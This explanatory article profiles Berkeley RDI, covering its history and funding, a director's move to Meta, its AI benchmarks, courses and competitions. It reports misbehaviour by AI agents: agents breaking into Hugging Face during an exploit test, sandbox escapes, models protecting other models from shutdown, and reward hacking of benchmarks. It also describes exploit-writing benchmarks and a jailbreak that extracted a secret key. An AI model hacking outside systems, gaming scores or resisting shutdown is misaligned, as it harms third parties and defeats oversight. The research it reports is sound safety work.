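# The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI)

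## What is Berkeley RDI, and how did a blockchain center come to work on AI?

The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI) is a research and teaching center at the University of California, Berkeley. It began with blockchains and is now better known for its work on AI agents, which includes security tests, open online courses and a yearly summit. Its directors are Professors Dawn Song, a computer scientist who specializes in security, and Christine Parlour, who works on finance. The center is campus-wide. UC Berkeley's *Operations & Partnerships Specialist (6298U)* (2025), a job notice from October, lists faculty and students from computer science, finance and economics, and law. Berkeley RDI's *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI (DeAI ’25)* (2025), a slide deck for potential sponsors, lists 18 faculty from Berkeley and affiliates around the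 world.

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself to finish a task. Where a chatbot would answer a question about a bug in a program, an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Its mistakes do more damage than a chatbot's because it acts on real files and accounts.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Whoever builds the benchmark chooses the tasks and the rule, so the comparison depends heavily on that person's judgment and independence.

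Decentralization technology means blockchains and related methods that let parties transact or compute without one trusted operator. A bank's customers have to trust the bank to keep its ledger, whereas on a blockchain many computers each hold a copy and follow a common rule for agreeing on the next entry, so no single owner can quietly rewrite it. Some blockchains also run programs, which led to decentralized finance, or DeFi, where people lend and trade through code instead of a bank or an exchange. For example, a borrower might lock up digital currency as collateral in a program that pays out the loan and sells the collateral if its price falls too far.

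### From blockchain courses to AI startups

Berkeley taught blockchain before the center existed. Song and three postdoctoral researchers ran a class in fall 2018. In January 2019, the university announced the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, a 12-week program that gave young companies mentors, office space and introductions to investors. According to CoinGeek, the Sutardja Center for Entrepreneurship and Technology, the group Blockchain at Berkeley, and the Haas School of Business were behind it. For the spring 2020 round, 140 startups applied and 17 got in, according to Cryptonewz's *Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator to Accelerate These 17 Startups*.

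The center appeared a little later, though its exact founding date is unclear. On February 2, 2022, the Algorand Foundation (2022), which supports the Algorand blockchain, announced a partnership with Berkeley to help the center develop certification courses in blockchain and DeFi. The announcement quoted the center's deputy director, Jocelyn Weber Phipps, referring to "our new Berkeley RDI Center," so the center had opened by then, probably not long before. Phipps also called the Xcelerator "our" program, which means the center had taken over all or part of an accelerator that others on campus had started three years earlier.

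There is better evidence that the DeFi course was the center's own work. It was a free massive open online course (MOOC) with 16 weeks of lectures, starting in fall 2021. On September 3, Kwan (2021) reported in *UC Berkeley Launches Defi MOOC to Students and Opens to The Public* that Song put early enrollment at more than 1,400. Five months later, Phipps put enrollment in the thousands, from more than 30 countries, and credited the center with leading the course.

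A second open course, on zero-knowledge proofs, followed in spring 2023. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For example, someone could show that an account holds enough money for a purchase without showing the balance. In a simple version, the checker sends a random challenge that a cheat could answer correctly only half the time. A cheat who faces 20 challenges has a 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> chance, or about one in a million, of answering them all correctly. Blockchains use more compact proofs of this family to save work. One computer does a long calculation and posts a short proof, and all the others check the proof instead of repeating the calculation.

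Crypto Notes' *Berkeley ZKP MOOC 2023 Spring*, a student's summary of the lectures, lists Song, Dan Boneh, Shafi Goldwasser, Justin Thaler and Yupeng Zhang as the course's teachers. Goldwasser has a Turing Award for work in cryptography, and Zhang had been one of the postdocs on Song's 2018 class. ZKProof's *Educational Resources about Zero-Knowledge Proofs* lists the course both as a MOOC and under a Berkeley class number, so Berkeley students could take it for credit.

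AI entered the center's public program in August 2023, when the center held its first summit on decentralization and AI at Berkeley. More than 1,000 people attended in person. The second summit, in New York in 2024, drew more than 500. The third, at Berkeley on August 3, 2025, covered how AI and decentralization technology can complement each other and how to build a complete set of open-source AI tools with no central owner. Berkeley RDI listed past speakers from both fields, including Noam Brown of OpenAI and the chief economist of Circle, a company that issues digital dollars.

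The Science of Blockchain Conference opened at Berkeley the next day and ran until August 6. The center hosted the conference, which dates from 2017 and is older than the center itself. It organized the event with Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research and the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts (IC3), according to IC3's *The Science of Blockchain Conference (SBC) 2025* (2025). Qwoted's *The Science of Blockchain Conference 2025* (2025) lists Boneh of Stanford, Ari Juels of IC3, and Song of Berkeley as program chairs. The conference's stated scope included little AI and ran from cryptography and distributed systems to the economics of digital currencies. Members of the University of Edinburgh's Blockchain Technology Lab (2025), for instance, presented work on decentralization and on consensus, the rules by which a blockchain's computers agree.

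By 2026 the accelerator had shifted its focus to AI and was called simply the Berkeley Xcelerator. Berkeley RDI's *Applications Open* invited startups "building at the frontier of AI" from anywhere in the world. The program still took no shares in the companies. Founders could present to investors at the center's Agentic AI Summit in August. The spring group also had an invitation-only evening with venture capital firms, which Berkeley RDI's *Berkeley Xcelerator Spring Cohort Showcase & VC Mixer* advertised as a showcase for AI and agent startups.

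### Why join AI to decentralization?

In its documents, the center gives the premises of an argument more than the full argument. It writes about making decentralized intelligence "universally accessible," protecting privacy and leveling the playing field. Together, these suggest roughly the following reasoning. The most capable AI systems need more chips, data and staff than most companies can afford. The few companies that can afford them decide who gets access, at what price and on what conditions, and customers cannot check which model produced an answer. Decentralization technology might weaken those companies' control. Many owners of ordinary machines could pool them to train a model, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model gave a particular answer without exposing the model itself. But a system that nobody owns would be no improvement if anybody could hijack it,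 so it also has to be safe and secure.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for something similar under the label d/acc, short for defensive or decentralized acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and need no central authority to run them. Sandbox Labs AI's *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025) recounts an event on this theme in Berkeley, where Song joined Buterin and Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, on a panel.

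The two aims can conflict, though. A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. At the 2026 summit, Song said, "Coding capabilities and cyber capabilities are two sides of the same coin." If that is right, anyone who releases a good programming model also releases one that is fairly good at cyberattacks.

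The d/acc answer is to make defense cheap and available to all, and one of Song's projects fits it well. Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song*, a page about her 2025 senior fellowship from that philanthropic funder, describes AI tools that write a program together with a mathematical proof that the program is secure. Users would not have to trust the AI or the company behind it, because anyone could check the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs work on the same principle, and this is probably the closest real connection between the center's blockchain and AI work. However, the tools do nothing to secure the old software that makes up most of attackers' targets.

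Song's career may explain the center's move to AI better than the argument does. She researched security before she researched blockchains. Her 2005 paper on dynamic taint analysis, which tracks untrusted data through a running program to see whether it ends up somewhere dangerous, became a classic of the field. Someone with her training would find familiar problems in both blockchain programs that hold money and AI agents that read strangers' emails and act on them, because both attract attackers.

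Little of the center's public output is now about decentralization. Its newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly*, has over 62,000 subscribers. The July 22 issue (Berkeley RDI, 2026) covered two new models with freely downloadable weights, an automated method for attacking models to find their weaknesses, and a proposal for a body to test models before release. It had nothing on blockchains. Freely downloadable models are the closest of these topics to decentralization, but a single company usually still develops each one.

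The October 2025 job notice seems to suggest the opposite. It describes the center's research almost entirely in terms of decentralization, listing scalability, provable security, privacy, and governance. But much of that text is old. Its sentence about the center as a global "hub and platform," with the DeFi course as the example, is nearly the same as one Phipps used in February 2022. The list of duties looks more current, and it says the new employee will research "AI and decentralization," in that order. A newsletter is also an imperfect guide, since it reflects what the center promotes and not everything its faculty study. Parlour's listed field, for example, is still finance and DeFi.

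### Who pays, and the move to Meta

Ripple, a digital payments company, had helped fund blockchain research projects and courses at Berkeley by early 2019, before the center existed. The center's own known supporters have changed as its focus moved from blockchain to AI. The first was the Algorand Foundation, whose announcement did not include the amount. Later income came from events. A standard ticket to the 2026 summit cost $499, and companies and foundations could pay to be sponsors. One sponsor was the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used software library for building AI models. Its chief technology officer was also scheduled to lead a workshop at the summit, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *AgenticAI Summit 2026* (2026).

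Some of the support goes to others rather than the center. Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the cloud company Nebius offered computing credits to startups in the accelerator. Schmidt Sciences funds Song's research, including a project on safety in systems of many agents. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit* (2026) names a Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation as joint host of the summit. These details show who contributes, but not how much each contributor or the university gives.

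In late June 2026 Song joined Meta, one of the companies that build AI agents, as vice president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops the company's most advanced models. Her role was to help shape Meta's work on AI safety and security. Many of her colleagues also joined from Virtue AI, a startup she had co-founded that sells businesses tools for attacking their own AI systems to find weaknesses and for blocking harmful behavior while the systems run. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* named two other founders among the hires, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the lab, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research group. Meta hired the team without buying Virtue AI, and the terms are not public.

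Song kept her post at the center at least through the summer. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, still described her as a Berkeley professor and co-director of the center. Six weeks later, the August 12 issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) listed both positions among her three titles. The issue does not specify whether she is on leave from the university or how she divides her time.

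Song's move to Meta matters because Berkeley RDI, which Song co-directs, tests AI systems sold by Meta and its direct competitors. The center's security benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitGym, measure how well AI systems find and exploit flaws in software. In June 2026, weeks before Song's move, the center introduced Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 industries. The systems in the first round included Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

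This could do harm even if nobody falsified a score. The people who run a benchmark choose which models to test and when, which kinds of task to include, and which failures to put in the headline. They may also see test questions that model developers should not see in advance. Smaller favors are possible too. The August newsletter described Muse Glimmer, a new Meta model, as a sign of AI becoming "more accessible," without reminding readers beside the item that a co-director works for Meta.

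Song also had a commercial interest before June, but a different one. A company that sells protection for AI agents benefits when research shows that agents are unsafe, while an executive at Meta benefits when Meta's agents look safe and other companies' agents do not. Meta had already given a workshop for the center's agent competition by February 2026.

The center's openness policy is the best protection on record. Papers and code from work it funds will "in general" be public, so a rival company that doubts a score can rerun the test. This guards against wrong scores much better than against a biased choice of what to measure, and it doesn't help with results that are never published. For unpublished results, outsiders would need to know whether Song steps aside when the center tests models from Meta or its competitors, and who decides in her place. The August newsletter discloses the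 tie to Meta but includes no such rule.

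## What has its research shown about the abilities and risks of AI agents?

The center's best-known research measures how well AI agents attack software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break a program's security, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Suppose a photo viewer reserves memory for a file name of 100 letters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into neighboring memory and crashes the program. The crash proves that the flaw exists but doesn't let the attacker steal anything. An exploit would be a file that makes the viewer run the attacker's own commands, which is much harder to write. The center's CyberGym benchmark tests whether agents can cause such crashes, and its ExploitGym benchmark tests whether they can write exploits.

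### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large amounts of random data to important programs and records which inputs cause trouble. The projects had already fixed each flaw, so the researchers had versions of every program from just before and just after the patch.

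The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the unpatched code. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and can run the program, look at the result and try again. The input counts only if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Without the second condition, an agent could score by triggering a different bug, which would usually crash both versions. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

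The best models in the paper reproduced around 20% of the flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% without extended reasoning, and GPT-5 rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when the researchers turned reasoning on. Models specially trained for ordinary software engineering reproduced 2.0% at most, so skill at repairing code did not carry over to reproducing flaws.

The agents also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They found some by accident, when an input they wrote for an old flaw also crashed the newest version of the program. They found others while searching 431 projects without a specific target. The researchers reported all of them to the projects' maintainers. These discoveries are better evidence of ability than the percentages, because information about the flaws could not have been in any model's training data.

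By June 2026 the scores had quadrupled. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model, only to verified defenders.

Scores this high make it hard to tell which model is better. The standard error for a model that solves a share p of n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about one percentage point for 84% of 1,507 tasks. The 1.8-point gap between the top two models could therefore be due to chance. Some of the unsolved tasks may also be nearly unanswerable because their descriptions are poor. People checked 300 of the task descriptions and found 96% adequate. If that sample is representative, about 60 of the 1,507 tasks have poor descriptions, while GPT-5.5-Cyber failed only about 217 tasks in total.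 Scores also aren't comparable if one developer ran every task and another ran a subset.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that several security benchmarks with scores near the maximum did not show how much better Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Developers have begun to replace such benchmarks. Anthropic used CyberGym in earlier system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 5, it listed five security benchmarks, adding ExploitGym and leaving out CyberGym.

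CyberGym is also limited to memory errors in programs written in C and C++. Such errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, but a high score is not evidence that an agent can, for example, trick an employee into revealing a password.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn an input that triggers a known flaw into an exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 involve the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

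The researchers check each success in two stages. First, they hide a new string, the flag, where the agent has no permission to read it, so an agent that submits the right string must have run code it should not have been able to run. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw or an easier one. On 58 attempts labeled by human experts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times.

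In the main experiment, agents had two hours per task with standard defenses off. The researchers then turned the defenses on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Solved with the assigned flaw | Share of 898 tasks | Still solved with defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
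| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |

The two leading models are far ahead of the rest, but the gap between them depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview leads by 37 tasks if only the assigned flaw counts and by 16 if any captured flag counts. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags through flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. These don't count under the stricter rule, although they are probably more worrying than successes on the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 led on the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three groups, by 22 tasks to 12.

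The highest possible score is unknown because the researchers do not have a working exploit for every task, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Two hours was also too short to show how many tasks the best model, Mythos Preview, could solve. In longer runs, it was still solving more tasks well past two hours, while Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped after 30 minutes.

The defenses include randomizing where a program sits in memory, so that an attacker cannot predict addresses. They stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82.5% of GPT-5.5's. Most real systems run with such defenses on, so the right-hand column is closer to the danger in practice. The column probably understates that danger slightly, because the researchers did not let the models retry tasks they had failed.

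The researchers also ran the tests with the companies' safety filters off. When they turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, the filters blocked 88.2% of GPT-5.5's attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the other attempts made no progress toward an exploit. However, the researchers used ordinary instructions in this test, and someone trying to get around the filters might do better.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the companies whose models were tested, took part in the study and employ seven of the paper's 16 authors. UC Berkeley directed the collaboration, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The academic authors designed the benchmark and the method. The companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped with some of the experiments.

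Anthropic's part was the largest. It ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, according to its post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Those trials used only the Claude judge, which had wrongly accepted two of the 28 attempts that human experts rejected. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change its first-place ranking. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but an extra instruction file for Mythos Preview is mentioned in the ExploitGym paper. Nobody has published a run without the file, so its effect is unknown.

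Scores have risen quickly since May. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 42.4% for the model of that name, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI lifted the six-hour time limit for its own two models and said they work fast enough for this to make little difference. The May results came from two-hour runs, so the rise from GPT-5.5's 13.4% to Astra's 42.4% somewhat overstates the progress.

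The models' training data may also have included old vulnerabilities. OpenAI raised this concern and tested Astra on newer flaws. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a similar benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, but scored 39.0% on a new version that used only flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may simply be harder to exploit, and some may be impossible. Still, the drop is a reason for some caution about the ExploitGym scores, because all of ExploitGym's flaws are old too.

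### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The same behavior had appeared in a mild form in the May results. Some agents decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and looked for another way to get to the flag. In a sealed test this only complicates the scoring, but an agent that can reach outside systems may go through someone else's computers to do so.

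Anyone who runs such a test therefore has to treat the agent as a possible attacker on the tester's own systems. Since a hidden flag and a judge protect only the score, protecting outsiders requires a separate barrier around the whole experiment, monitoring of the agents while they work and a quick way to stop them. Researchers have to switch off the safety filters to learn what a model can do, which makes the barrier more important.

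OpenAI later built a test modeled on the incident, with tasks so hard or impossible that an agent might overstep its limits. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48.2% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so a lapse might be harder to spot.

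Incidents of this kind led another developer, Anthropic, to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in security evaluations. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the next version, Mythos 5.2, escaped from its test environment less often in controlled tests.

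In their 2026 peer-preservation study, Song and colleagues found that models acted to protect other models from shutdown. Critics objected that the setup had steered the models toward this result, and the researchers replied that the behavior matters whatever its cause.

### BenchJack

An agent that attacks the scoring system is an extreme case of reward hacking, or raising a score without doing the task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues, all at Berkeley, built a tool called BenchJack to find flaws in benchmarks that allow reward hacking before agents exploit them. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark awards points, list its weaknesses and write a program that collects the points without solving anything. Running the program through the official scorer then shows whether it works.

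Berkeley RDI researchers audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found 219 flaws, including a major one in every benchmark. Their tool BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

Most of the serious flaws came from misplaced trust. Some benchmarks run the agent in the same environment as the scorer, where it can interfere with the scoring. Others leave the answers where the agent can find them, or accept the agent's results without checking them. Scoring rules can be so loose that an answer passes because it looks right. When an AI model does the grading, text in the answer may influence the grade.

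A benchmark that is open to cheating can still give accurate scores if no model cheats, but some models do. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier METR finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being told to.

Repairs worked only on benchmarks with a sound design. A first round of patches blocked almost all the original tricks, but BenchJack then found new ones. The patches cut the share of tasks open to cheating by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had strengths such as keeping the agent well separated from the scorer. After up to three rounds of repair, under 10% of the tasks in those four were still open to cheating, and BenchJack could no longer cheat at all on two of them. The other benchmarks would need to be redesigned. Even on the four repaired benchmarks, a more capable agent might find openings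 that BenchJack missed.

None of the ten benchmarks was the center's own. ExploitGym avoids some of the common mistakes because the flag is outside the agent's reach and changes with each run. But it relies on an AI judge, which the researchers list as a weak point. Auditing CyberGym, ExploitGym and Agents' Last Exam would be an obvious next step.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam tests professional work instead of attacks on software. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) count 1,490 tasks, slightly fewer than the center's usual figure of over 1,500, and 323 of the 1,490 were still waiting for a final quality check. Only 150 tasks are public, to keep developers from training their models on the rest.

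The tasks come from projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. An agent might have to lay out a circuit board, calculate legal fees from a billing register or extract the accounts from a company's annual report. The agent gets a computer with the profession's usual software, and a program compares its work with a reference that the agent can't see.

In July, Berkeley RDI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.6 out of 100 across 152 tasks, counting partial credit. Its full-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it met every requirement, was 30.6%. The fully passed tasks account for 30.6 of the 53.6 points, so Sol earned about a third of the credit on average on the tasks it failed. Partly correct work may be of no use to a client who needs a working circuit board.

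OpenAI's September announcement gives GPT-6 Astra 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam without naming the measure. An archived results page, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, shows that this is Astra's average score and that its full-pass rate was 34.2%. Comparing the 59.3% with Sol's full-pass rate of 30.6% would wrongly suggest that Astra was twice as good. On either measure, Astra was about four to six points ahead of Sol's July results.

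The newest results, from November 2026, are for version 1.1, which has 122 public tasks. They appear in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark.

| Model | Full-pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 38.5% | 68.4% |
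| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Only four tasks separate first place from fourth, so the order at the top means little. Muse Wonder, from Song's new employer Meta, ranks eighth of the 15 entries. Results from different versions are hard to compare. Astra's full-pass rate was more than eight points higher on version 1.1 than on the archived page, while Sol's hardly differed from its July figure.

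When the benchmark was new, almost every agent failed the hardest tasks. GPT-5.5, using OpenAI's Codex software, fully passed 38.1% of the easiest tasks and none of the hardest, on which its average score was 11.2. Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 and found that in roughly three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used specialized software, which suggests that they lacked professional knowledge more than computer skills.

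The benchmark leaves out work that a program cannot check. For instance, its designers would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Many professionals spend much of their time on open-ended work like the first task, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent could do that part of their jobs.

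## Who takes its courses on AI agents, and what do its competitions produce?

The center also teaches people to build and test AI agents. It has run three free online courses on agents since 2024, and about 40,000 people had registered by January 2026. The courses led to two competitions and the Agentic AI Summit, a yearly conference at Berkeley.

### The courses

Song taught the first course, on large language model agents, in fall 2024 with Xinyun Chen, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Guests gave most of the 12 lectures. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind explained why models solve harder problems when they write out the intermediate steps, and Jim Fan of Nvidia spoke about robots. Students took a quiz for each lecture, wrote an article and did three lab assignments. The course also had a hackathon, a contest to build working software, which ran for eight weeks from mid-October, according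 to ACTION, a research institute led from UC Santa Barbara in which Song is an investigator.

The second course, Advanced LLM Agents, followed in spring 2025 and covered reasoning in more depth. In one of three consecutive lectures on mathematical proof, Thomas Hubert presented AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check. Song's project on programs that come with a proof of their security depends on similar methods.

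The third course, Agentic AI, began on September 15, 2025, and dealt more with building agents and running them in businesses. *Shaping the Future with Agentic AI*, a review by the participant Ajaykumar k v, lists company speakers for eight of the 12 lectures: two each from OpenAI and Nvidia, and one each from Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Sierra. The August 12, 2026 newsletter did not announce a fourth course, but one may have followed, since Berkeley RDI was still advertising the third five days before it started.

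Judging by their titles, only two lectures in each of the first two courses and one in the third were about safety or security. Song gave the last lecture of each course, on how to build safe agents, and in 2024 it also covered AI policy. Ben Mann of Anthropic gave one of the other two, on the company's policy of adding safeguards as its models become more capable, and Charles Sutton gave the other, on using AI to find vulnerabilities.

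The lab assignments focused more on safety, at least in 2024, when two of the three were about attacking and defending models. One student wrote in a blog post, *LLM Agents MOOC*, that they got GPT-4o-mini to reveal a secret key by telling it an absurd story about an intern called Bilbo Baggins and a wizard who spoke in code. The student called these labs "super-fun" and found attacking easier than defending.

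The same student was less happy with the lab on AutoGen, a toolkit for building agents. In AutoGen, one agent suggests using a tool and a second agent uses it, which the student found "very strange." The student also described the lectures as weighted toward academics and research papers, compared with another course for practitioners.

Ajaykumar k v, who completed the fall 2025 course, most valued a practical lecture by Clay Bavor, a co-founder of Sierra. Bavor recommended measuring whether an agent is consistent, for example with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds at the same task in all k tries. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. A business with millions of customers would care more about the 43% than the 90%. Sierra also had something to promote, because the lecture presented the company's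 own test, τ²-Bench, which had a track in the center's competition.

Two blog posts are little evidence, and people who drop out of a course seldom review it. The enrollment figures don't help much either. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream* listed over 25,000 registered learners before the August 2025 summit. *Announcing*, its launch notice for the second competition that fall, listed over 32,000. By January 7, 2026, Berkeley RDI put the number at about 40,000.

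These totals cover the whole series, and PyTorch's *AgentX–AgentBeats Competition* shows that they count registrations. The center does not appear to have published how many people finished a course or earned a certificate. Free online courses usually lose most of the people who sign up, so probably far fewer than 40,000 people did the coursework. The center describes its learners as builders, researchers, engineers and enthusiasts from around the world, but doesn't say how many of each there are.

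### The competitions

The first competition, AgentX, accompanied the spring 2025 course. It had one track for startup ideas and one for research, according to Berkeley RDI's *AgentX Workshop*. Nearly 1,000 teams from more than 100 countries entered, and 28 judges chose 15 to present their work in person that August, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *DSAI Team Wins First Place in AgentX International Competition* (2025). The university's team won first place for multi-agent systems.

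The winning entry, EvoGit, lets many agents write a program together without central control. It uses Git, the standard tool for recording successive versions of code. Each agent takes an existing version, makes a small change or combines it with another version, and saves the result for others to build on. People can also use Git to look at any version and step in. The design would have suited the center's earlier work on decentralization.

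In the second competition, AgentX–AgentBeats, entrants first built benchmarks for testing agents, then built agents. Most benchmarks come with their own software, so developers usually have to connect an agent to each one separately. AgentBeats, the competition's platform, turns each benchmark into an agent, called the green agent, that loads the tasks, prepares the environment, checks the results and reports the score, according to OUNLP (2025), a lab that took part. The agent being tested is called the purple agent. Both use the same messaging protocol, so a developer can connect an agent once and run it on any benchmark on the platform.

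Ni, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents*, used AgentBeats to build a test of logical reasoning. Their testing agent sends premises and a conclusion to the agent being tested, which must judge whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The testing agent enforces a time limit and scores the answer. It also records whether a failure was a timeout, a crash or an unreadable answer, to distinguish technical failures from reasoning errors.

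The researchers tested two agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reasoned step by step in ordinary language and got 73.9% of 203 questions right. The other translated each question into code for a logic solver and got 86.7%. The solver checks whether all the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If that is impossible, the conclusion must be true. The second agent gained most on false conclusions, where its accuracy was 77% and the first agent's was 44%.

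Even a well-built testing agent can't make up for a bad question. Ni and colleagues checked the questions with a theorem prover and repaired some automatically, but 39 of the 203 still needed human review.

More than 1,300 teams had signed up by the time the competition's first phase closed on January 15, 2026, though some may have had only one member. When Berkeley RDI announced the winners in February, it praised the "impressive number of submissions" but did not say how many there were.

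One prizewinner, NAAMSE, tests the security of AI agents. *Red-Teaming for the Agentic Era*, the project's own site, reports that it won second place but doesn't name the track. NAAMSE draws on more than 125,000 prompts meant to make an agent misbehave. It tries some of them, scores the agent's responses, and changes the prompts over many rounds to find ones that get past the agent's defenses. It also sends ordinary business requests, because an agent that refused everything would be safe from attack but useless.

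Ashleyn Castelino and Keshav Dalmia, two business students at the University of Illinois, continued from the first phase to the second. They worked on text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a plain question such as "Which products sold best in May?" into a database query written in SQL. Models sometimes use invalid functions or refer to tables that don't exist. The students' green agent scores a model's queries on seven dimensions, including accuracy and efficiency. It came second in its track, which was the most competitive according to Turner (2026) in *Gies Business grad students earn runner-up honors in major agentic AI hackathon*.

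By April the two students were building a purple agent to do well on their own test. A high score would be little evidence of the agent's ability, because they knew exactly how the test was scored. The competition partly avoided this problem because the organizers chose which green agents counted in the second phase. Their list for the final round doesn't include a text-to-SQL test, so the students may have had to enter their agent in other tests.

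The second phase opened in late February. The center planned three rounds, called sprints, each covering a few subjects, and later added a fourth for general-purpose agents. Agents in the fourth sprint had to take at least five tests from at least three categories. The judges looked for agents that did well across many tests at low cost, without special code for particular tests. These criteria are sensible because an agent with a stored table of answers can top one leaderboard and be useless on other tests.

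Two teams tied for first place in agent safety on the Pi-Bench test in the third sprint. One of them, Pegasus, also won the cybersecurity track, which used the center's own test, CyberGym. Berkeley RDI's list of winners gives no scores, so it is unclear how safe the two teams' agents were.

Many of the tests in the final sprint were established benchmarks, such as OpenAI's MLE-Bench. In the first phase, entrants could improve existing benchmarks as well as build new ones. Converting an old benchmark saves work for everyone who uses it later, but it may also carry over scoring flaws like those BenchJack found.

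The center advertised more than $1 million in prizes and resources. Much of this was probably credit for computing services rather than cash. OpenAI offered credits of $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000 to the top three teams in each of two tracks, or $32,000 in all, and Hugging Face offered another $10,000 in credits. Participants could also sign up for computing credits from Lambda and Nebius, according to Berkeley RDI's *AgentX*.

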